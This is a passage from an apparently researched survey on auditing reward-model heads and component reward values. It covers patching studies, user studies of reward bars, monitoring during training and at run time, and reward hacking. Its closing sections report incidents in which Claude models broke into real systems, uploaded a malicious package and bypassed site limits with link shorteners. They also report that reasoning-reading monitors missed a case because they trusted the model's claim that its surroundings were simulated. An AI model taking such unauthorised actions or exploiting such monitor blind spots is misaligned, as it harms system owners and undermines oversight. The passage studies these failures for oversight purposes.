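|---|---|---|---|
| Make one fact wrong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Leave out a requested step | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Remove a needed safety warning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The matching head falls most in each of the first three rows, but only the helpfulness head does well. Its drop on the wrong fact is appropriate because a wrong answer is less helpful. The correctness head falls by 0.6 when the response omits a step, even though everything left in it is true, so it seems to measure completeness as well. The safety head changes barely more for a missing warning than for rewording, so this test provides little evidence that it measures safety.

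The edits have to cover different ways a response can have or lack a quality. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the judges noticed more often when an edit broadened a claim (changing "may relieve headaches in adults" to "may relieve headaches in everyone") than when it made the claim more certain (changing it to "relieves headaches in adults"). The difference was about 12 percentage points on average, and all seven judges showed it. An honesty head could likewise catch one kind of overstatement and miss another. For a safety head, the pairs should include harmless requests where the better response is an answer, since Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models would have passed a test made up only of requests that should be refused.

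Leaving a step out of a response makes it shorter, and ArmoRM's verbosity correction then raises the response's other scores, which could hide a real drop in helpfulness. An auditor should therefore test the heads before and after the correction, and keep the two responses about the same length where possible.

Existing test sets may not be balanced in this way. Chen and colleagues found that rules based only on surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In one part of RewardBench, the preferred response was kept no longer than the rejected one to try to control for length, so always choosing the shorter response was correct for 59.7% of pairs. An auditor should check how well length alone predicts the labels before concluding that a head detects a quality.

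Automatic measures of a quality can also be misleading. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's study, people who considered a quality important tended to prefer models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not prefer responses that scored higher on text measures of it. For example, a count of factual-sounding details might not measure what readers mean by factuality. If a head's scores don't match such a count, either could be wrong.

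### Contributions and effects in *reward-lens*

A head may distinguish the test pairs using a cue that the auditor didn't think to vary. Changing parts of the network can reveal what the head's score depends on. Calculating how much each part contributes to the score is quicker, but *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a part's contribution poorly predicts the effect of changing it.

*reward-lens* is a software library for examining reward models. Nadaf tested it on ArmoRM and on Skywork-Reward, a model of similar size with a single score. Each network has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately. That makes 64 components. Each adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the final score is a weighted sum of that total:

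r = w·h₀ + Σ_k w·c_k + b

Here h₀ is the input before the first layer, c_k is what component k adds, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Component k contributes w·c_k, so the contributions add up exactly to the score.

Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of patching. Patching a component means running the network on the preferred response but replacing that component's activity with its activity for the rejected response. The effect is the resulting change in the score. Nadaf patched each of the 64 components and calculated the rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the effects.

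| Type of test pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If contributions predicted effects, these numbers would be close to 1. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward components made the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. But the largest effects came from the first two feed-forward components, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention component, at 6.09. Every later layer depends on the first, so changing it disturbs the whole calculation.

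Nadaf suggests that the late components had little effect because parallel routes through the network compensated for the change. This can't fully explain the result for the last component, which is followed only by a rescaling step. That component may have contributed about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its activity would change little, however large its contribution was.

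The evidence is thin because each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. Patching all the components for one pair took about 30 minutes, while calculating the contributions took about 10 seconds. Nadaf calculated the contributions for about 695 pairs per model.

The experiment also tested network components, not ArmoRM's named heads. "Helpfulness", "correctness" and "safety" in the table are types of test pair. For ArmoRM, the library by default sets w to the average of the weights of all 19 heads. Contribution and effect can't differ in this way for the heads themselves, because setting a head's score to zero removes its term from the sum. Nadaf's result is therefore a reason to doubt claims about which parts of the network produce the safety score, but not claims about how much that score adds to the total.

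An auditor could adapt the method to test whether a head measures what its label says. The library can return the 19 heads' weights separately, and all the heads read the same final list of numbers, so one patched run can show how every head's score changes. The responses in each pair would need to differ in only one quality, and Nadaf's RewardBench pairs were not designed that way.

Nadaf also compared the ten components that contributed most for each type of pair. Any two types shared at least nine of the ten in Skywork, but only six to eight in ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes the smaller overlap to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. But ArmoRM's backbone came from a conventional single-score model and was frozen while the heads were trained, so that training could not have made the backbone's components more specialised. The difference may come from the two models' earlier training, or from the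 weights used to calculate the contributions. The comparison also covers only contributions, which did not predict the effects of patching.

Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that names for patterns inside a network also need checking. Nadaf used contrasting examples to extract directions in the network's internal activity to represent concepts such as confidence and hedging. Pushing Skywork's activity in the confidence direction raised the score by 0.77 per unit, and pushing it in the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so both directions may have raised the score because they partly captured general quality.

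### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova changed individual neurons instead of whole components. They trained 54 small reward models, each with a single score, on preference judgments about helpfulness only, harmlessness only, or both. For each objective, they selected the 10% of neurons most active on its data and set their activity to zero.

Removing the selected neurons from the harmlessness models reduced accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points. The individual test results are more informative about the label. Accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points on six of the tests but rose by 25 and 27 points on the two that reward a model for answering. The selected neurons evidently promoted refusal, even where it was wrong. In the helpfulness models, removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness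 tests by about 5.

About half the neurons selected for either objective were selected for both, compared with 30% when the researchers chose the same proportion of each layer at random. The shared neurons mattered most in the models trained on both objectives:

| Neurons set to zero | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
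| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

With an overlap of one half, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but the size difference alone is unlikely to explain effects at least five times as large.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from the single-objective models into the mixed ones. They scored each test +1 if activity from the helpfulness and harmlessness models changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 if in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the same neurons seem to carry conflicting information for the two objectives. On helpfulness tests the average was only −0.04, which is weak evidence of conflict.

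These models have no separate heads, so the study doesn't show whether any head's label is accurate. It does show that two objectives can depend on many of the same neurons, which could also happen when several heads share one backbone. Sharing neurons would not make the labels wrong, because two heads can weight the same neuron differently.

To test a safety head, an auditor could find the neurons most active on safety data, set them to zero and repeat the test with single-quality pairs. If the label is valid, the safety head should lose more of its ability to tell safe from unsafe responses than the other heads lose on their own pairs, and more than it loses when the same number of random neurons are removed. Setting neurons to zero can put the network into an unfamiliar state. *reward-lens* checks for this problem during patching by flagging any result far outside the network's normal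 range of activity.

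## What people learn from seeing the components

People can misread component values even when the values are accurate and correctly labelled. Researchers usually show them as reward bars, a chart with one bar for each component value of each action. Their experiments have tested how well people can describe how an agent works, predict its next action, rank the objectives it favours and find faults in its reasoning. A display that helps with one of these tasks can hinder another.

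### Describing an agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people could describe how an agent chose its actions and predict what it would do next. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controls a tank surrounded by four objects, such as forts, cities and other tanks, and has to attack one of them. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to its own side. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

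The reward has six components, which separately cover damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. With four possible targets and one bar per component for each, the chart has 24 bars. One group saw these bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. To make these maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its health, and used brighter colours where the change affected a component's value more.

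Participants went through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each one, they predicted the agent's target and gave their reasons, then saw what the agent did and the explanation assigned to their group. At the end, they described the agent's method. The researchers scored these descriptions, giving 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They also gave small bonuses and deductions.

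The group that saw both bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = .005). The gap, estimated from the published statistics, was about 23 points, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = .012), by a little under half a standard deviation. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086). Neither explanation alone did significantly better than no explanation, but Anderson and colleagues report no direct test of the combination against bars alone, so people may not need both.

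Much of the benefit of bars may come from the idea that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen bars. The idea earned each person 25 points, which accounts for about 10 of the roughly 14 points by which people with bars outscored people without them on average. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so people who saw them had already been given part of the answer.

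*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same 124 people at greater length. Among people who saw no explanation or only saliency maps, those with more experience of strategy games tended to give better descriptions (correlations of 0.44 and 0.31). Among people who saw bars, the correlation was −0.02 without maps and −0.19 with them. Bars may therefore make up for a lack of experience, though each group had only about 30 people.

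### Predicting the next action

Predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group. Accuracy depended mostly on which decision people were predicting. On four decisions, at least 75% of people who saw no explanation chose the right target. On two others, every group did no better than guessing.

Bars seemed to help people predict the agent's choice when an enemy tank was on the map. Many people expected the agent to attack a weak tank that was threatening a friendly city, but it attacked another enemy. Anderson and colleagues count 19 people as predicting that choice, and 68% of them had seen bars. None of the six components covers enemy tanks, so people may have inferred from the labels alone that the agent had little reason to attack one.

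On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant with no explanation gave that reason, while one with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, which objects were enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets.

The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4% of its total), compared with 10 (about 0.8%) for the other three groups combined. However, this group could open four rows of saliency maps, while the group with maps alone had one row, so the extra time doesn't come only from combining two displays. People who saw bars also reported more mental effort than people who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation.

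The 2020 analysis found that people with bars often predicted the agent's action by imagining what its bars would look like. They did this on more than three of the 14 decisions on average, compared with one for people who saw only maps. People who saw only bars also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. This did not clearly make their predictions better or worse. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a later summary by the same laboratory, rates bars as more helpful than saliency maps for prediction. The 2020 analysis is more detailed and more cautious. It reports that the groups with bars were most accurate on five decisions and that the group with only maps was also most accurate on five.

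These results provide little evidence of how well people read the bars for a decision in front of them, because participants predicted each action before seeing its bars. The test was whether they had learned a general rule from earlier decisions. The scoring was also strict, giving no more credit for predicting the agent's close second choice than for predicting its last. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) examines how to measure such predictions.

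### Working out what an agent prefers

Septon and colleagues tested whether people could tell which objectives an agent favoured. Their highway agents earned rewards in different proportions for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. Their Pac-Man agents gave different weights to normal pills, power pills, ghosts and dying. For each pair of objectives, participants said which one the agent favoured or that it was indifferent between them.

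The researchers compared bars with policy summaries, which show an agent's behaviour in a selection of situations. Some people saw situations where, by the agent's estimates, the choice of action mattered a lot, while others saw a random sample. Within each group, half saw short videos and half saw still images with bars. The analysis covered 127 people for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man.

Bars improved the rankings in both games (p between .014 and .018 for the highway, p < .001 for Pac-Man). Choosing important situations helped only in Pac-Man (p = .002, without bars). Septon and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes, but the highway p-values suggest a correlation of roughly 0.3 between seeing bars and ranking well. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a study of another explanation method, reports that participants who saw bars scored 60% of the maximum.

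The paper gives average success rates for two agents that were hard to read:

| What people saw | Agent that favours speed | Agent that favours ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations, video | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Random situations, bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important situations, video | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Important situations, bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

With three possible answers, a guess would be right about a third of the time. The bars helped a lot with the driver. For the ghost hunter, nobody did better than guessing, though showing important situations helped more than the bars did.

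Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured participants who saw the bars. In Pac-Man, the researchers had determined each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, so these participants could see some of the numbers behind the correct answers. The researchers also trained the agents with HRA, so the bars may poorly predict what each agent would collect.

A bar's height depends on how much of something the agent expects to collect as well as on how much each unit is worth, so a tall bar doesn't necessarily mean a large reward per unit. Their Pac-Man agents, for example, earned 1 point for a normal pill and 5 for a power pill, but the maze has only four power pills and many normal ones, so the agent with equal weights concentrated on normal pills.

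Amitai and colleagues used a similar ranking task to compare bars with videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In their first study, with 115 people, the average success rate was 0.45 with bars, 0.42 with the videos and 0.64 with both. People who saw only a summary of the agent's behaviour scored 0.31. A second study, in which 49 people tried all three explanations, gave nearly the same results. Participants in that study always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised their scores with it, but the first study did not have this problem.

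Some of the improvement may have come from having a second set of bars to compare rather than from the video. The combined display showed bars for both actions, while the bars-only display seems to have shown them for just the chosen one.

People's opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last, although it gave the best results. In the first, people who saw only the summary had the lowest success rate and the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Participants in *GANterfactual-RL*'s study were also dissatisfied with explanations that improved their understanding.

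### Noticing faults

Only people who saw the bars noticed the tank agent's fault, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". The agent's values for damage to friendly forts were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, although once trained it never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no choice. This happened because SARSA training includes the effects of the agent's random exploratory moves in its value estimates.

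Only eight of the 62 people who saw the bars described the fault, but nobody in the groups without bars did. If bars made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from the two groups with bars would be about 0.3%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers singled out this idea from 18 after comparing the groups.

Those who noticed it could not tell what caused it. One suggested that the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to attack its own side. The bars made that a sensible guess, but the researchers found the real cause by looking at how the agent had learned.

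Guiding people through a review may matter as much as the display. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews. Reviewers write down what they think should happen, watch what happens, explain why and record what they have learned. Two groups looked for faults in an agent that played a game based on StarCraft 2, but only one group used the procedure. Both saw the same explanation, a tree of the actions the agent had considered and the states it expected to follow.

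People who followed the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any given fault. Dodge and colleagues report that these participants described 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for those who didn't follow it, and that a larger share of their reports were correct. The experiment did not use reward bars, so the benefit could be larger or smaller with reward bars. Participants in Anderson and colleagues' study also made a prediction before each explanation, and most still missed the paranoia.

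More information about alternative actions doesn't always help people find faults. *ACTER* (2024) explains an agent's failure by looking for changes to its earlier actions that would have prevented the failure. In its user study, these explanations did not make non-experts better at diagnosing or correcting failures.

### How many components to show

Twenty-four bars were too many for some readers. To explain one choice in the tank game, an auditor could show six differences between the chosen target and a single alternative. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) can shorten a longer list.

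To find faults, though, the auditor should keep the original values available. Suppose the friendly-damage value is −80 for one enemy target and −78 for another. The MSX might leave out the difference because it is only −2, and the reader would then not see that the agent expects a large penalty whichever enemy it attacks. Participants could see the paranoia because they were shown the values themselves. An audit page could show the differences first and let the reader open the full set of values, which fits the 2020 paper's advice to provide explanations on demand.

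People may want more information than they can use. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) reports a study in which 82 participants preferred explanations that gave plenty of information and covered the agent's strategy rather than a single action. The study measured which explanations participants thought helped them, but did not test what they had understood.

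### Which comparison to show

An auditor can learn which alternative a reader has in mind by asking them to predict the agent's action before showing the decision, as in an after-action review. Many of Anderson and colleagues' participants expected the agent to attack the threatening tank, so they needed a comparison with that target even if the agent's second choice was another fort.

The display should show both actions, so that readers don't have to remember one of them. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked 51 people to predict an agent's moves in a maze while looking at a decision tree. A complete tree gave the agent's action in every situation. A contrastive tree gave the action only where it differed from a simple rule that participants had memorised. Elsewhere, participants had to apply the rule.

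People answered faster with the complete tree when it was smaller than the contrastive one and when both were large. Contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when much smaller. Accuracy did not differ significantly. Nearly everyone could recall the memorised rule, so forgetting doesn't explain the result, but applying the rule may have taken extra effort. An RDX is contrastive in a different sense. It compares two actions and gives the reader nothing to memorise. The experiment is therefore not evidence against comparing actions, but it is a reason to print both actions' values beside the differences.

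Videos of the two outcomes can help if the outcomes differ noticeably. Amitai and colleagues first chose moments with a large gap in Q-value between actions. But in their highway game, the car often returned to its original path after one different action, so the two videos looked almost the same. They then chose moments by how much the value of the situation differed seven steps later.

### When to show the inputs

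A saliency map is worth adding when the reader needs to know what a component value depends on. In the tank game, 15 people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. On one decision, everyone who saw only the bars chose the wrong target, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that they needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. However, people who saw both the bars and the maps did no better than guessing on that decision.

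The auditor could show a map for one component at a time when the reader asks for it. In the tank game, each of the 24 bars had five maps, too many to study in the eight minutes allowed for most decisions.

### How to show uncertainty

None of these experiments tested how people read uncertainty in reward bars. The nearest evidence is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared several ways of explaining machine-learning systems in a study of 286 people. It reports that counterfactual explanations had benefits and confidence scores had shortcomings, so a label such as "90% confident" may not be enough to convey the uncertainty in a reward bar.

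The display should also make clear that the bars are uncertain forecasts, even if the agent used exactly those numbers to choose. An auditor with a simulator could put the agent's estimates next to measured results. For a car that swerved, the display might show the agent's crash values beside crash counts from the simulator, such as 2 in 200 runs after swerving and 10 in 200 after driving straight.

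Error ranges should be shown on the differences between actions. Suppose three retrained value networks estimate the crash value at −1, −3 and −5 for swerving and at −5, −7 and −9 for driving straight. Each network's estimates differ by 4, but if the ranges are drawn on separate bars, they meet at −5, and a reader might conclude that the advantage of swerving is in doubt. The networks could still share an error, so the simulated count is the better check.

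A language model can turn these numbers into a paragraph, as TalkToAgent does, but none of these experiments tested written explanations with reward bars. Fluent text could make an unreliable estimate sound certain, so the numbers should stay beside it.

Research on other AI systems doesn't settle these choices either. In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) describes earlier findings on whether explanations improve people's decisions as inconsistent. Before relying on a display, an auditor could plant a few known faults in an agent and count how many the intended readers find with and without the bars.

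## Using component values to oversee agents

Overseers can consult component values when they design an agent, while it trains, while it runs and after something goes wrong. The evidence is best for design, where researchers have used component values to find real problems in simulated agents. They did not compare developers working with and without the values, so it is unknown how much time the values save.

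### Design review

When an agent behaves badly, developers often change one part of its design and retrain it. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that component values can help developers find the right change sooner.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards accounted for most of their Lunar Lander agents' decisions. The agents landed safely on the standard task, but this reliance suggests they might follow the shaping rewards even in situations where those no longer lead to a safe landing. A designer could reduce the shaping weights, retrain the agent and see whether it still lands. Juozapaitis and colleagues do not report trying this.

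MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different algorithm and a different measure. They averaged each component's influence over ten training runs of their own lander. The shaping rewards for position, tilt and speed kept a large influence throughout, which they call a possible overreliance. The crash penalty had a lot of influence at first and less later. Several components never had much influence, and they suggest these may be unnecessary or need more attention. A low average is a poor reason to delete a component, though, because a penalty with 80% of the influence in 2% of states and none elsewhere averages only 1.6% but may prevent every crash.

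In the researchers' second case, the landing prediction stayed flat after touchdown. The other components' predictions were also flat, but these were correct because the agent had little more of those rewards to collect. Seeing that only the landing component was wrong led the researchers to a missing input, how long the lander had been still. Adding it improved the predictions, but they tested it only on separate value models, so the experiment doesn't show that it improves landing, which the agent could already do.

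Diagnosing the third case, the walking robot that learned to stand still, led to a repair. While the falling penalty dominated early in training, the robot's predicted and actual forward progress were both close to zero, so the critic was not simply misjudging how far the robot would get. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty first and then avoids the movements that would teach it to walk.

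When the researchers gradually raised the penalty's weight from 1% of normal, the robots made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 training steps, averaged over ten runs. The forward-progress component also had the most influence from early on, but that is weaker evidence, because lowering the penalty's weight automatically lowers its influence. The robots trained without the change eventually learned to walk well too, so the benefit was faster learning. The method suits a simulator better than a real robot, which would fall often while the penalty was low.

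Anyone repeating the experiment should check the schedule. The paper gives the weight at step t as

w(t) = tanh( 0.0004 × (t − 100) )

after the first 100 steps. This formula reaches 0.96 at about step 5,100, but the paper reports that the weight came close to 1 after a million steps.

### Monitoring during training

Developers could watch the same curves during training and step in when one looks wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test an automatic alarm, and their results suggest that a simple one would go off too often. The falling penalty also dominated early in runs that later succeeded, so an alarm triggered by early dominance would have interrupted robots that were going to recover.

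Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, did test a warning sign, for language models trained on several rewards at once. They prove that, for a small training step of a certain kind,

change in average R_m ≈ η Cov(R_m, R)

where R_m is one component reward, R is the total and η is the size of the step. The covariance is calculated over the responses the model currently writes to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. If responses with a high total tend to do badly on one component, training will reduce that component.

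Here is an invented case with three equally weighted rewards.

| Response | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

If the model writes each response half the time, the covariance between accuracy and the total is about −0.03. An overseer with the separate scores could predict that accuracy will fall.

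The negative-covariance warning missed some of the worst declines. On a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance for about 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance. In a summarisation task, the score for covering the article's content fell from 0.241 to 0.054, with a negative covariance for only 1.9% of prompts. Lu and Jiang explain that their result describes a single update and can't be used to predict the effect of many. Regularly measuring each reward on test prompts revealed all three declines, so it is the more dependable monitor.

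A controller called COVER raises a reward's weight when the reward's covariance drops below a target. With the highest target tested, the fall in mathematics accuracy from its peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101. The weight on accuracy grew to 74% of the total, which lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER did not prevent the collapse in the summarisation task.

### Flagging actions at run time

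An agent could also pause and call a person when a component value crosses a threshold. If a crash carries a reward of −100, a crash value of −20 means roughly a 20% chance of crashing, ignoring the discount.

MacGlashan and colleagues did not test an alarm based on a component's influence, but their influence trace for one run of the walking robot suggests how one might behave. An alarm on the component for falling would have gone off at the edge of the pit, which was an emergency, and again when the robot was stuck, which was not.

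False alarms quickly outnumber real ones if accidents are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 flights crash, a flag that catches 8 of the crashes and goes off wrongly on 2% of the other flights produces about 208 alarms, of which only about 4% are real. Rare accidents can also make the forecasts less accurate, as with the positive crash values in MacGlashan and colleagues' lander.

Developers of language-model agents already use run-time flags that do not involve component values. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a testing environment.

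In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents, and the live blocking monitors reliably did. Another set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the most serious case because they relied on the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. A reward head for harm could make the same mistake if it read the same text.

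### Review after an incident

Juozapaitis and colleagues built software that suits incident reviews, which start from a recorded run. A user loads a trained agent and a saved run, steps through the run, and compares any two actions at any point. The software can load several agents at once, so a reviewer can also check whether a repaired agent would choose differently in the state that led to the accident. The researchers used it to diagnose their lander that crashed on purpose, which is encouraging, but they had built the tool themselves. Khanna and colleagues ran a controlled test of after-action reviews, but it did not use component values.

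Reviewers can't judge a forecast by one outcome. If an agent predicted a 5% chance of a crash and then crashed, the forecast may still have been right. To check, reviewers should collect other occasions on which it predicted about 5% and count the crashes. If 30 out of 100 ended in a crash, the agent underestimated the risk. If about 5 did, it estimated the risk correctly and acted anyway, so the designers may need to raise the crash penalty.

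### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward measures success. Separate components help expose it when the agent gives up one named objective for another. In Lu and Jiang's programming task, separate scores showed that the model's programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 while the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

Component values can't show the loss of a quality that nobody scored. In the summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 while faithfulness to the article rose, because a summary with almost no content has few errors. Without a score for coverage, the record would have shown only an improvement. Nadaf's *reward-lens* library includes an index for qualities that a set of tests measures poorly, but somebody has to list those qualities first.

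Components also give false reassurance if the agent exploits a flaw in one of the heads. A model that learns to sound confident may raise the output of a flawed "correctness" head without giving more correct answers. Every component then looks normal, and only a separate check of correctness would expose the problem.

#### Does training on several qualities help?

Some researchers have found that reward models trained on several qualities are harder to exploit. An early example, ODIN (2024), learned separate rewards for quality and length so that a language model could not raise its score by writing more. Zhang and colleagues later compared ODIN with their jointly trained reward model, which has a preference head and several quality heads.

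Each reward model was used both to train a small language model with PPO and to pick the best of up to 405 responses. A larger reward model, trained on more preference data, supplied a "gold" score. If the score being optimised rises while the gold score falls, the language model is probably exploiting the reward.

With a conventional reward model and familiar prompts, the gold score rose slowly under PPO and then fell, while the reward model's own score kept rising. With ODIN and unfamiliar prompts, the gold score rose a little when the model was used to choose among responses but fell under PPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correcting for length alone is not enough. With their jointly trained model, the gold score rose in both uses, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

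This is good evidence for joint training but weaker support for using separate scores as a safeguard. The jointly trained model did about as well when the researchers used its preference head and ignored the quality heads, so the protection seems to come from what the backbone learned. When they trained the two kinds of reward model separately and combined the results, the combination was worse at choosing among responses than the conventional model alone. The gold score was also another model's estimate, not a human judgment. With a stronger backbone, even the conventional model showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts.

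*Pragma-VL* trained three reward models for text and images on the same data, then used each to train a language model with GRPO. With the single-head reward model, the language model gave stock refusals to harmful and legitimate questions alike and performed far worse than the untrained model. The second reward model, which learned helpfulness and harmlessness first and then how to combine them, brought only small gains. The third, which learned everything together, did best and reduced the success rate of attempts to provoke unsafe answers from 48.75% to 31.66%.

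An auditor could have used separate heads to spot the stock refusals. Under *Pragma-VL*'s labelling rules, an unexplained refusal scores −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, on scales from −2 to 2. Accurate heads would have shown that refusing harmless questions reduced helpfulness without improving harmlessness. However, GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the trained models, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's own preferences.

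The network in *Pragma-VL* predicts helpfulness, harmlessness and, separately, the weighted score used in training, so the weighted sum of the first two need not equal the third. If helpfulness is 1, harmlessness is 0 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted score should be 0.7. If the network predicts 1.4 instead, the two named scores account for only half the reward, and an auditor should report the other half as unexplained.

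#### When objectives interfere

Lu and Jiang found that a model scored on several qualities can often get a high overall score by improving one and neglecting the others, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues reason. Lu and Jiang trained three small language models to be accurate, concise and clear, using ten ways of combining the rewards. In 19 of the 30 runs, one objective fell clearly below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy.

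To check that the training method wasn't simply unstable, they also trained one of the models on accuracy alone. It finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when trained on all three rewards with fixed weights, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives.

The results depended more on the model than on the method. Eighteen of the 19 cases involved two versions of Qwen2.5, an older open model. Its successor, Qwen3, usually improved on all three objectives, so a developer can't assume that weights that worked for one model will work for the next.

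The two sets of findings are compatible. Training a reward model on several qualities can make its score harder to exploit, but a language model trained on a sum of scores can still give up the objective that is hardest to improve. Keeping the scores separate lets an overseer see this loss but does not prevent it.

### Why training on a head weakens it as evidence

A head that scores ordinary responses accurately can become misleading once a model has been trained to raise the head's scores, because training favours responses that the head scores too highly as well as good ones.

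The effect can be large. Suppose a head's score equals true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring response out of 100 will score about 3.5 above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above, and the difference is error. Reinforcement learning can make this overestimate worse by leading the model to write responses unlike any in the head's training data.

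The head's score still affected which response won, but it is no longer good evidence that the response has the quality the head is named after.

For that, an overseer needs a measure that had no part in training. In the same calculation, a second head whose errors are independent of the first head's would score the chosen response at about 1.8, the correct value. But if the two heads' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second would score it at about 3.2 and seem to confirm the first head's estimate. Heads on a shared backbone may well have correlated errors, so a separate model or human ratings make a better check. A check also loses its value if developers repeatedly choose the version of a model that scores best on it. Anthropic kept an evaluation of biased reasoning out of training for its September assessment and used it to compare successive Claude models.

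The problem is more direct if developers penalise the component values themselves. If training penalises an agent whenever its crash head predicts a value below −10, the network can avoid the penalty by learning to predict fewer crashes, even if the agent crashes just as often.

### Asking why a deployed language model acted

Overseers of language models already have to explain specific actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts such actions by Claude into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits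 During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These categories describe what Claude did, and the same action can have different causes. Claude might use a link shortener because training rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, or because it mistook the limit for a technical fault.

For its September assessment of the more severe incidents, Anthropic looked for causes by reading Claude's written reasoning, asking it follow-up questions, examining its internal activity, and rerunning the model from chosen points in the record with the evidence changed. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It has since concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed.

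The reruns showed that two models attacked for different reasons. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger hints that they were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's behaviour as biased reasoning and reckless pursuit of the task, and Opus 4.7's as a failure to check whether the target was allowed.

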